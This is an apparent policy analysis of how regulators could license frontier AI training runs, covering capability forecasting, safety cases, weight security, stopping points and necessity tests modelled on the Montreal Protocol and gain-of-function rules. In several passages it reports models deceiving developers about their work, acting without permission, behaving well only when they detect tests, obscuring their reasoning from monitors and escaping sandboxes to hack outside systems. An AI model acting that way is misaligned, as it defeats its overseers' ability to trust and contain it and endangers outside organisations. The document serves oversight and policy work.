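A reviewer deciding whether to license a training run has to judge a model that nobody can examine yet. The developer can offer only indirect evidence, such as facts about its earlier models, data, buildings and plans, and an argument connecting that evidence to the proposed model.

How much safety evidence is missing depends on the stage of training. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describes two main stages. During pretraining, the developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text, called a token, across an enormous collection of data. The developer then brings out particular abilities with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the developer has a base model to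 test. A reviewer therefore has the least evidence before pretraining, the stage that Pachocki considers the main source of unpredictable abilities.

### Forecasts from smaller runs

Before a large run, a developer can train several small models, measure how well each predicts text it has not seen, and extend the trend to the planned size. The usual measure is log-perplexity. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct token at position *i* in a text of *n* tokens, then its log-perplexity is

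*L* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower number means better predictions. Pachocki gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave the correct token rose only from 37 to 47 percent.

A developer could therefore forecast *L* correctly and still know little about what its model will be able to do. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which value of *L*. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. The measure also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored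 about the same despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, so a forecast of log-perplexity would have missed it.

Researchers disagree about whether they can forecast a model's abilities before training it. Nautilus' *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* describes a 2022 project that tested models on 204 tasks. Scores on most tasks rose smoothly with model size, but on others they stayed near zero and then jumped. A Stanford team replied that the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a near miss, such as 376 for 100 + 278, the same zero as nonsense. With partial credit, the improvement looks gradual, and a developer can extend the trend to larger models.

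Partial credit is less helpful when the harm is all or nothing. An attack on a computer network might take 50 steps, all of which have to work. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack in about 0.5 percent of attempts. At 95 percent per step it succeeds about 8 percent of the time, and at 99 percent about 60 percent. A forecast that was wrong by a few percentage points per step would therefore be far off about how often the attack succeeds.

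Some scores have risen very quickly in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which humans can solve every environment. It reported a best score of about 0.5 percent at the test's release in March, 30 percent in July and 63 percent in September on its standard setup. The scores come from different models, so they do not prove that a single run produced a sudden jump. But a regulator trying to predict scores a few months ahead from the March results would have had almost no trend to extrapolate.

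A reviewer can check a developer's forecasting by requiring a dated forecast before every run and comparing it with the results. The record will be short, however, and even if a developer's last five forecasts were all correct, its true error rate could be as high as 45 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The developer in the imagined application does not have even that record, because it badly underestimated its last model's ability to write malicious code.

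The agency would also need its own measurements. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, OpenAI calculated its log-perplexity figures on internal code that outsiders cannot check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. The agency could partly solve these problems by keeping a secret collection of text and scoring every developer's small models on it.

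### Tests of the previous model

The previous model already exists, so the agency or an outside laboratory can repeat the developer's tests on it. Good results support a claim about the new model only if the two are similar enough, and two recent OpenAI models were not. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes an interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

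A reviewer cannot tell from one case how often behavior gets worse between versions, but the case does show that a successor will not always behave at least as well as the model before it. More encouragingly, OpenAI's tests caught the problem once the model existed.

A test can also be too easy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model fails half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a license rule set a limit at 40 hours, a model that solved nearly all of METR's tasks might be at 17 hours or at 100, and the developer could not honestly report it as below the limit.

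Some models detect when they are being tested and may behave well only then. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 ordinary tasks and cannot tell a test from real work, the chance that 3,000 tests all miss the behavior is about 5 percent. If it detects nine in ten tests and behaves well in those, the chance is about 74 percent. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of both tests and training.

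Monitors can sometimes detect this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls a model more "monitorable" if, for example, it writes down its intention to cheat. But Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that Pachocki acknowledged in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A monitor that worked on the previous model may therefore work less well on the next one, and the developer cannot measure the decline until it has a version of the new model to monitor.

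### Training data and methods

A developer can show the reviewer its training plan, which is better evidence of how the model is likely to behave than of what it will be able to do. In reinforcement learning, a badly designed task may reward a model for cheating and so teach it to cheat. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers use both AI agents and people to find faulty tasks, and that they penalize attempts to exploit them. It also recommends hiding the model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitors that read that reasoning.

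An agency could check this work by planting faulty tasks among the genuine ones. If the developer's review caught 45 of 50 planted faults and also found 900 genuine ones, the agency would estimate that about 100 genuine faults remained. Genuine faults may well be harder to find than planted ones, in which case the estimate is too low.

Showing that clean data produces a well-behaved model is harder. OpenAI hoped to reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for more reinforcement learning. This suggests that it blamed the later stage of training for the deception, but doesn't identify what went wrong there. Anthropic is reviewing both its reinforcement learning tasks and its pretraining data, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If leading developers are still working out which data causes which behavior, a reviewer should give limited weight to a promise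 that the data is good.

### Security of the weights and the training environment

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. The computers that will hold the weights exist before the run, so a reviewer can check security more directly than any other part of an application, for example by having a government team try to break in. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve developers' policies and found that eleven covered the security of model weights, which makes it one of the most widely accepted safeguards.

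Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect the weights better. It also moved training and use of its most sensitive models to computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A reviewer would still have to ask how many remained, since a large number of repairs can result from a thorough search, weak initial security or both.

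Security must also keep the model from acting on outside systems while it trains. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside restricted software environments called sandboxes, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. These tests can reveal gaps, but the applicant's new model may be better at hacking than any model used in them.

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped controlled test environments, and some hacked other organizations. OpenAI tightened its network restrictions after the July attack on Hugging Face, but in September an agent got through a remaining gap and contacted a public chatbot. The company has concluded that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A licensing agency would be ignoring that experience if it approved a run because the sandbox had passed every test so far.

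A reviewer also needs to hear from people other than the managers who sign the application, because an application can be complete and accurate on every listed point even when the most important warning appears only in an employee's email. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman) reports that two employees told executives, months before the escapes, that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests, and that the executives ignored them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found a similar problem in Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance masked "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

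### Stopping points

A developer that cannot forecast its model's abilities can promise to measure them during training and stop if they pass a limit. This limits the damage from a wrong forecast, though how well depends partly on how far apart the measurements are. OpenAI's early policy, as *OpenAI preparedness framework* summarizes it, called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. It also had the company fine-tune the model to bring out these abilities before testing, so that a half-trained model would not look safer than it was.

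*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that one important ability, learning a new task from examples in a prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The imagined run would use 4 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer tested at 10²⁶ and after each doubling, its last chance to stop the run would be the test at 2 × 10²⁶, halfway through. Testing after every 10 percent increase would take 15 rounds from 10²⁶ to the end, and each round takes time and leaves expensive chips idle.

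The plan also needs numbers. Eight of the twelve policies compared include conditions for halting development, but many of these let the developer judge whether they apply. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It names neither the thresholds nor the tests, so a reviewer could not enforce a license that repeated its language.

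Agencies can test a stopping plan before training by staging an emergency. A reviewer could trigger an unannounced alert at night and time the response. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors raising a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if everyone met these targets, the model might keep running for an hour, which could be long enough for a fast automated attack.

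### How a safety case is built

Even with six good reports on these subjects, somebody has to explain how they fit together to show that a run is safe. A safety case provides that explanation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply the term to decisions about deploying a system in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers development, including training, and proposes that developers explain why a system is safe enough to build as well as to release.

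A safety case starts with a claim that is precise enough to be false. For the imagined run, the claim could be that the overall chance of grave harm is below 0.5 percent between the start of training and the agency's decision on whether anyone may use the finished model. The developer might then argue that grave harm in this period could happen only if a thief obtained the weights, the model acted outside its environment, or an employee misused the model, and that it has made each of these unlikely enough. Each supporting claim needs evidence, and the developer should state the assumptions on which that evidence depends.

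| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will steal the weights | Break-in attempts by a government team | Real attackers are no more skilled than the team |
| The model will not act outside its environment | Escape tests with earlier models, and no internet connection | The new model is not much better at hacking than the models in the tests |
| Monitors will catch dangerous behavior | Planted examples of misbehavior, and timed drills | The model's reasoning still reveals its intentions |
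| Employees will not misuse the model | Restricted access and tamper-proof records | Nobody can bypass the access controls |
| The developer will stop if abilities pass a limit | Tests at fixed amounts of computation, and an automatic pause | No dangerous ability appears and does harm between tests |

Writing down the assumptions makes it easier to see when a single false one would weaken several safeguards. Suppose isolation, monitoring and the emergency stop each have a 10 percent chance of failing against a model that tries to escape. If the failures are independent, all three fail 0.1 percent of the time. But a model clever enough to get through isolation is probably also better at hiding from the monitors and acting before anyone can stop it. If the other two safeguards each fail half the time once isolation has failed, independently of each other, the chance that all three fail is 2.5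 percent, 25 times as high. Before accepting a developer's claim of "defense in depth", a reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

The argument can also fail by leaving out a way that harm could occur. In the example, someone might use the unfinished model to write code for other systems, and the model might insert a flaw that causes damage later. The developer would have to add this danger to the list or forbid that use. Evidence for the listed claims doesn't protect against a danger missing from the list, so the reviewer needs people whose job is to look for omissions.

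### OpenAI's proposal for reinforcement learning

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be as strong as a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers may struggle to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

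The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that OpenAI also wants a member of another team to write a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk. The training team must answer the dissent. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company would also have a plan to pause every affected run if someone discovered a problem that invalidated the case, such as a new security hole.

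The proposal amounts to a presumption of denial inside a company, where any of several people can refuse. It sets no standard of proof, and everyone with a veto works for the applicant. A public agency could still adopt much of it. A dissent written by a developer's own staff would be useful to a reviewer because its author knows the systems better than an outsider could, provided the author is not punished for harsh criticism.

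The guidelines cover only part of a licensed run. The Indian Express notes that they apply to reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. They also leave out pretraining, when the reviewer knows least. OpenAI's process for complying with existing laws does not fill this gap, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies risk assessment to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and in some cases internally.

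According to Mynavi News, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a risk assessment when a company begins training a new frontier model, as well as before internal use and public release. Anthropic's own delay suggests that an assessment before pretraining might chiefly cover the security of the weights and the quality of the training data.

### What the developer must prove under a presumption of denial

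Under a presumption of denial, some gaps in a safety case should always lead to refusal, because the developer can close them before the run starts. An agency should refuse a run if nobody has tried to break into the cluster that will hold the weights, if the developer knows of a route out of the training environment and has not closed it, if the stopping plan contains no measurable limit, or if the developer has not tested its monitors on the previous model. Refusal in these cases delays the run and makes it safer.

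Knowledge of what the new model will be able to do differs from other missing information because no one can supply it before training. If the agency denies a license whenever this knowledge is missing, the presumption of denial becomes a ban on any run that goes beyond existing models. If the agency overlooks the gap, the presumption protects the public only against careless developers.

No developer could now convincingly show that a run four times larger than any before it had less than a 0.5 percent chance of causing grave harm across pretraining, reinforcement learning and internal use combined. The forecasts are too weak, and each safeguard depends on assumptions about the model's abilities. A developer might be able to prove a claim about pretraining alone. During pretraining, the model predicts text and does not need tools, a network connection or users. If the developer supplies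 none of these, the most likely routes to grave harm are theft and misuse by insiders, and a reviewer can gather evidence about both.

The agency could then license pretraining based on the developer's security and require a new safety case before reinforcement learning, when the developer could support it with tests of the actual base model. The specimen clause for a presumption of denial already allows a license for part of a run. Some risk would remain, because a finished base model is worth stealing even if its developer never receives permission to continue. The security standard for the pretraining license therefore has to be strict enough for the most capable model the run might plausibly produce, not just the one forecast.

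### What the reviewer must prove under a presumption of approval

If the law presumes approval, the reviewer needs evidence against this particular run to refuse a license. That could be a demonstration of a specific defect, such as a sandbox that lets agents reach the internet, or intelligence about a credible threat, such as a foreign government's hackers already having access to one of the developer's suppliers. A failed test is the simplest ground. If the previous model exceeded the agency's limit for help with biological weapons and the developer plans to train a stronger one with the same safeguards, the reviewer has a good reason to refuse.

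A reviewer who finds a defect may not need to refuse the license. The developer can usually fix a hole in a sandbox within weeks, so the reviewer might approve the run on condition that an independent team confirms the fix. But if the same kind of hole appears three times, that is evidence that the developer can't reliably contain any model, which is a much harder problem to fix.

The reviewer's main problem is that the developer holds almost all of this evidence. An arrangement OpenAI made in November 2026 gives some idea of what outsiders could see. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can examine model versions saved during training, source code, training data, test results and monitoring systems. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's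 largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. With similar access, a licensing agency could find specific defects.

The arrangement also limits the assessors. OpenAI and each assessor agree on the scope in advance, and the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A licensing agency could accept restrictions on publication, since it needs the evidence only to make a decision. But it could not let the applicant choose the scope, because it would then look for defects only where the applicant allowed.

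A law that presumes approval has to give the agency its own right to enter the developer's premises, copy records and question staff in private. It should also let the reviewer assume that any record the developer withholds is evidence of the suspected defect.

Amodei's proposals contain elements of both presumptions. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports that Amodei wants to give independent evaluators "employee-like access," which would help an agency that had to prove danger. Mynavi News reports that he would let the authorities, under clear procedures, halt internal training that poses an unacceptable risk to society, which appears to put the burden of proof on the government. He would also let the authorities stop training when a model reaches a set level of capability without meeting the matching safety standards. Once a model reached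 that level, the developer would need to show that it had met the standards.

### Whether staged evidence can be enough

Some critics think that no evidence available today could justify training more capable models. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that Amodei believes excellent operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with current systems, but considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate for the systems that come next. He also doubts that meeting every item on OpenAI's list would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Representative Greg Casar calls for a legislative ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control."

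OpenAI concedes part of this argument in *People must remain in control of the future*. It accepts that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably tried to do what they wanted, if it were vastly beyond their understanding. It therefore proposes limits that would rise as safety techniques improved. A critic could reply that OpenAI has not shown that the techniques will ever catch up.

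Amodei opposes a pause. He writes that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely. On this view, developers should proceed in steps and use the evidence from each step to decide on the next. OpenAI took a similar approach in August, when it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained smaller models, tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment.

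Staged evidence works best against dangers that grow gradually and that tests can detect before they cause harm. If a model's hacking ability rises steadily, a developer that tests often can stop in time. Stages protect much less against theft, because a thief can take the weights from any checkpoint. They also protect little if the model has learned to recognize the tests, because the results would be falsely reassuring at every checkpoint and a reviewer might take their agreement as confirmation.

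To guard against that last danger, the reviewer needs a way of observing the model that works without fooling it. OpenAI proposes that the condition for passing the first capability threshold should concern how well people can monitor a model, and Pachocki mentions developing a successor to the monitors that read written reasoning. If such a tool existed and worked on each new checkpoint, an agency could reasonably license a run one stage at a time under a presumption of denial. Until then, a series of good test results is a much stronger reason to permit a small step beyond existing models than to permit a run four times as large.

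## Evidence that a training run is necessary

To show that a training run is necessary, a developer has to give evidence that it serves an important purpose that no less dangerous means would serve. This is separate from safety evidence, which concerns what might go wrong in the run. A developer with an excellent safety case may want to train a model that can do little more than its current one, while a developer with a weak safety case may be trying to find a treatment during an epidemic.

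The approval threshold, *B*/(*B* + *H*), depends on whether the run is necessary, because *B* counts only the benefit that a refusal would prevent. Let *V* be the value of the result the developer wants, *r* the chance of getting it with the run, and *a* the chance of getting it without. Then *B* is roughly (*r* − *a*)*V*. Suppose the result is worth $50 billion and the run would raise the chance of getting it from 20 to 30 percent. *B* is then $5 billion, and if a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the regulator should approve the run if its risk is below about 0.5 percent. If better use of existing models would raise the chance to 28 percent without the run, *B* falls to $1 billion and the threshold to about 0.1 percent.

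A law could require applicants to show both safety and necessity, let strong evidence of necessity make up for weaker evidence of safety, or leave necessity out. Requiring both makes sense when each license does harm beyond the risk of the run itself, as in an international pause where one country's exception encourages others. Letting necessity offset risk is closest to the formula. A net benefit of $50 billion would justify a risk of up to 4.8 percent, nearly ten times the limit for a $5 billion run. But applicants would then have a strong reason to exaggerate the benefit, so a legislature might cap how far necessity can raise the limit. Leaving necessity out suits low-risk runs, for which even a modest benefit is enough to justify the risk.

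No country is known to apply a necessity test to training runs. The closest precedents come from chemicals and virology.

### The Montreal Protocol's essential-use test

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. In 1992 its member governments adopted a test for exemptions, set out in the UN Environment Programme's *Decision IV/25*. A use is "essential" only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including cultural and intellectual life. It must also have no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment. Governments may permit new production for an essential use only if users have taken every economically feasible step to limit use and emissions, and existing stocks cannot meet the need.

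Only a company's government can nominate the company's use. It must do so at least six months before the meeting where the member governments decide together, or nine months for some chemicals. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel then advises on how much of the chemical the use requires and for how long, whether stocks could supply it, and how to make substitutes available sooner. In later reports, the panel also considers whether uses that once qualified still do.

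The best-known essential use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) was to propel the medicine in asthma inhalers. Governments approved thousands of tonnes a year for this use in the late 1990s. By the mid-2010s they approved very little, even though patients still needed inhalers, because manufacturers had developed other propellants.

Methyl bromide, a pesticide that strawberry and tomato growers used to sterilize soil, had a looser test under the Montreal Protocol. A government could nominate a use as "critical" if losing the chemical would cause "significant market disruption" and growers had no feasible alternative, so economic loss to one industry could count as need. For 2005, the first year after developed countries phased it out, the United States received exemptions for about 9,500 tonnes, more than all other countries combined. Critics objected to the amount, partly because American companies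 already held large stockpiles. The American exemption fell to about 235 tonnes by 2016, its last year. In 2013 the treaty's executive secretary still listed methyl bromide exemptions among the challenges facing developing countries, according to UNEP.

The stockpiles also led to a lawsuit, *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), in which an environmental group argued that the US government had allowed more new production than the treaty's members had agreed to. A federal appeals court held that the members' decisions were not law that American courts could enforce. If an international body reviewed exemptions from an AI pause, its refusals might likewise have no effect on a developer unless each country's own licensing law gave them force.

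### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and a small part of it makes dangerous viruses worse to learn how a pandemic might begin. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for studies likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. The U.S. Government (2014) allowed an exception if the head of the funding agency found the research "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security."

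The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, initially identified 18 projects that the pause might cover, according to ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reported that NIH's director, Francis Collins, later said the pause had stopped 21 projects and that 10 of them eventually received exemptions. Within about two months of the start of the pause, NIH had let five MERS studies and two influenza studies continue, according to *News Scan for Dec 18, 2014* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

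The MERS researchers wanted to adapt the virus to mice so that they could test drugs and vaccines, because ordinary mice resist infection with the natural virus. They argued that their changes would make the virus worse for mice but probably not for people. Thomas Inglesby, a prominent critic of earlier bird flu experiments, found this convincing, according to KPBS's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014). The exception was written for urgently needed research, but low risk may have helped the MERS studies just as much.

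The government planned to finish its review within a year, but the pause lasted more than three. Eleven of the 21 projects never received an exemption. How much harm the wait did depends on whether other research answered their questions in the meantime or the answers came too late to be useful. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the government's biosecurity advisory board, feared that the pause had delayed vital research. Other scientists wondered whether the work would move abroad, according to WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017).

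NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft by a working group of Stanley's board, had concluded that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits did not justify their risks. The framework that replaced the pause in December 2017 left that judgment to reviewers, who applied eight criteria. One required the applicant to show that no equally effective and less risky method could answer the same scientific question.

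Marc Lipsitch, then an epidemiologist at Harvard, pointed out a flaw in this criterion in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. If a proposal asks whether one particular natural strain can easily evolve to spread among ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the proposal will always pass. Lipsitch thought the answer would not be very useful anyway, because every natural strain is different.

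Reviewers considered only four projects under the framework. They accepted two bird flu projects after finding no safer way to answer the same questions, but recommended changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. They found the riskiest parts of the other two unacceptable as proposed. All four had already passed NIH's scientific review, so the reviewers did not treat scientific merit as enough. But four cases are too few to show how strictly they applied the test of alternatives.

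Policy became much stricter in May 2025, when President Trump's Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH staff listed projects that the order might cover, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. The agency's leadership overruled them and demanded the full list, according to OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. According to 虎嗅网's Chinese-language article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), forty projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026; about half were on tuberculosis, a treatable disease that spreads slowly.

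In July 2026 the White House approved a lasting ban on federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the result could seriously harm society. The existing suspension was to continue until agencies had issued guidance and set up the new reviews. Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an independent body reviews borderline projects to confirm that they fall outside the ban. Agency heads can request a 30-day review instead of the usual 90-day one for research that is required for an emergency response or critical to national security, if its potential benefits exceed its risks. Showing that research is necessary can therefore speed up its review but cannot exempt it from the ban, and the policy has no equivalent of the 2017 criterion on safer methods.

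Necessity still matters indirectly, because a footnote to the definition of banned research says that reviewers should weigh any help with medical countermeasures against the possible harm. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026) notes that a project's treatment depends on whether it has a "substantial risk" of a banned outcome or only the potential for one. Lipsitch, who has long favored stricter oversight, said that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to the article on 虎嗅网.

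### Questions for a training application

An agency that wanted evidence of necessity could ask a developer five questions:

- What result does the developer want, and how would anyone know that the run had achieved it?
- Why can't an existing or smaller model produce that result?
- What would society lose if the developer waited?
- Who would benefit, and who would bear the risk?
- Can the developer confine the finished model to the stated purpose?

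A developer should have to show that the training run is necessary for a benefit to people outside the laboratory. If it could instead say that it wants to learn what a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations can do, it could use Lipsitch's loophole, because no smaller run can answer that question.

To rule out alternatives, the developer should report what happened when it tried them. It could give its best existing model more computing time per problem, connect it to specialist software, or train a small model on data from the relevant field. The Montreal rule on existing stocks suggests also checking whether another company already has a suitable model. Developers would dislike relying on a competitor, but if the competitor's model can do the job, a second one adds risk for little public benefit.

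The developer must also show that the larger model would probably succeed where the others failed. This is difficult to show before training, as safety is, because both require forecasting the model's abilities. A developer that says nobody can forecast the dangerous abilities cannot also claim to be sure of the useful ones.

Restricting a product to its approved use is harder for AI than it was for inhalers. The CFC in an inhaler is gone once the patient has used it, but a model remains after it has served its purpose, and someone can copy it. A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model for medical research will want to sell it for other uses, and customers will ask for it. The license could require the developer to apply again for each additional use, and to delete the model if the agency refuses every application.

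### A medical, a defense and a commercial claim

Suppose the developer from the first section says it needs its run of 4 × 10²⁶ operations to find drugs for resistant tuberculosis. The purpose would easily meet the Montreal standard. It would be harder to show that there is no alternative, since a model trained only on chemistry and biology might do as well with far less computation, perhaps too little to need a license. Waiting might also do less harm than it seems. If there are enough promising compounds but too few clinical trials, finding more compounds six months earlier will not bring a treatment forward. The developer could restrict the model to a few hospitals and laboratories, but someone who stole it might use its biological knowledge to make a weapon.

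On these facts, the reviewer should ask the developer to try the smaller model first. The claim that the training run is necessary would be much stronger during an epidemic with no treatment, after several smaller models had failed.

A defense ministry might support the run because it wants to find flaws in military and hospital software before a hostile state does. It can confine the model better than a drug company could, by keeping it on a classified network. However, the ability to find flaws is as useful for attack as for defense, so other governments may not believe the stated purpose. The danger of waiting depends on whether the hostile state is still training its own models. If that state has joined the pause and inspectors can verify its compliance, the run is much less urgent.

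The evidence that a training run is needed for defense will often be secret, and the ministry making the claim may be the only body that can assess it. Under the 2014 pause, the agency that funded the research decided whether it was urgent enough to exempt. The Montreal process is a better model for an international pause because governments decide together on each other's nominations. Their experts would need clearance to see at least the tests of existing models, and a government that refused to share anything would not get the exemption.

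A developer might claim that a training run is necessary because customers want a better programming assistant. This claim fails the Montreal test if existing assistants keep society running well enough. It might pass the methyl bromide test if the developer could show that many businesses would lose money without the run. The approval threshold treats commercial and other benefits alike, so $5 billion in savings for ordinary businesses raises *B* as much as $5 billion in better health care. A legislature that excludes commercial benefits therefore needs a reason other than the threshold, such as keeping the number of exceptions small enough for other countries to tolerate.

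The developer would also lose less by waiting during a pause than in an open market, because its licensed competitors would face the same restriction. The developer could hardly promise to confine the model, since the purpose of the run is to sell access as widely as possible.

### How each presumption uses the answers

Under a presumption of denial, necessity is part of the applicant's case if the law mentions it. The specimen clause for that presumption concerns only safety, so a developer could satisfy it without giving any reason for its run. A legislature that wanted both could add:

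> The applicant must also persuade the Agency that the run serves a purpose necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society, and that no alternative on the Agency's published list would serve that purpose in time.

The list matters because nobody can rule out every conceivable alternative. Without the list, an official could always suggest one more method for the developer to try.

If the law lets necessity offset risk, the agency might approve the tuberculosis run during an epidemic even though its two experts still disagree about the run's safety. But a strong purpose should not excuse gaps that the developer could close, such as a known route out of the training environment. The Montreal rule similarly requires even essential users to take every economically feasible step to limit emissions.

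Under a presumption of approval, the lack of a good purpose matters only if the law makes it a ground for refusal. Otherwise the agency must approve a run that repeats what existing models already do, provided that it finds no serious danger. A legislature could add:

> The Agency may also refuse the license if it demonstrates that an existing model available to the applicant would serve the stated purpose.

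The agency could more easily prove that a training run is unnecessary than a developer could prove that it is necessary, because the agency needs only one working alternative. It could run the applicant's test problems on an existing model and publish the score. However, the developer would then have a reason to describe its purpose vaguely or choose problems that no existing model can solve. The agency should therefore be able to reject a purpose that nobody can test.

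### Whether regulators can judge need

A common objection is that officials are poor judges of what society needs. Customers and researchers know their own needs better than an agency does, and the most valuable uses of a general technology are often ones nobody predicted. Ron Fouchier, the Dutch virologist whose bird flu experiments started the gain-of-function controversy, told NPR that any analysis of risks and benefits would end in "a judgment call by someone, somewhere."

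American health care offers some support for the objection. In 1974 Congress pressed states to make hospitals prove a need before building or expanding, to control costs. It repealed the federal law in 1986, but many states kept their own versions. These state laws often let existing hospitals object to a competitor's application, and critics say hospitals use this power to keep rivals out. Large AI developers could do the same by telling an agency that their own models already meet the need.

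Regulators could charge developers for the risk of a run instead of judging whether the run is needed. If a run had a 0.3 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the fee would be $3 billion, and a developer that expected to gain less would withdraw. But regulators would still have to estimate the risk, and willingness to pay is an unreliable guide to public benefit. A developer might pay mainly to take customers from a rival, while a charity with a promising treatment for a disease that mostly affects poor people could not afford the fee.

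The objection applies more strongly to judging how important a purpose is than to checking for alternatives. An agency can test whether an existing model solves a given set of problems, but it has no comparable test of whether society needs the solutions. A legislature that distrusts its officials could therefore list the acceptable purposes itself, as export rules do for flight safety and humanitarian needs, and leave the agency to decide only whether a run is the least dangerous way to achieve one of them. No list will anticipate every emergency, so the law would also need a quick way to add a purpose with an expiry date.

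## How the presumption changes what developers submit

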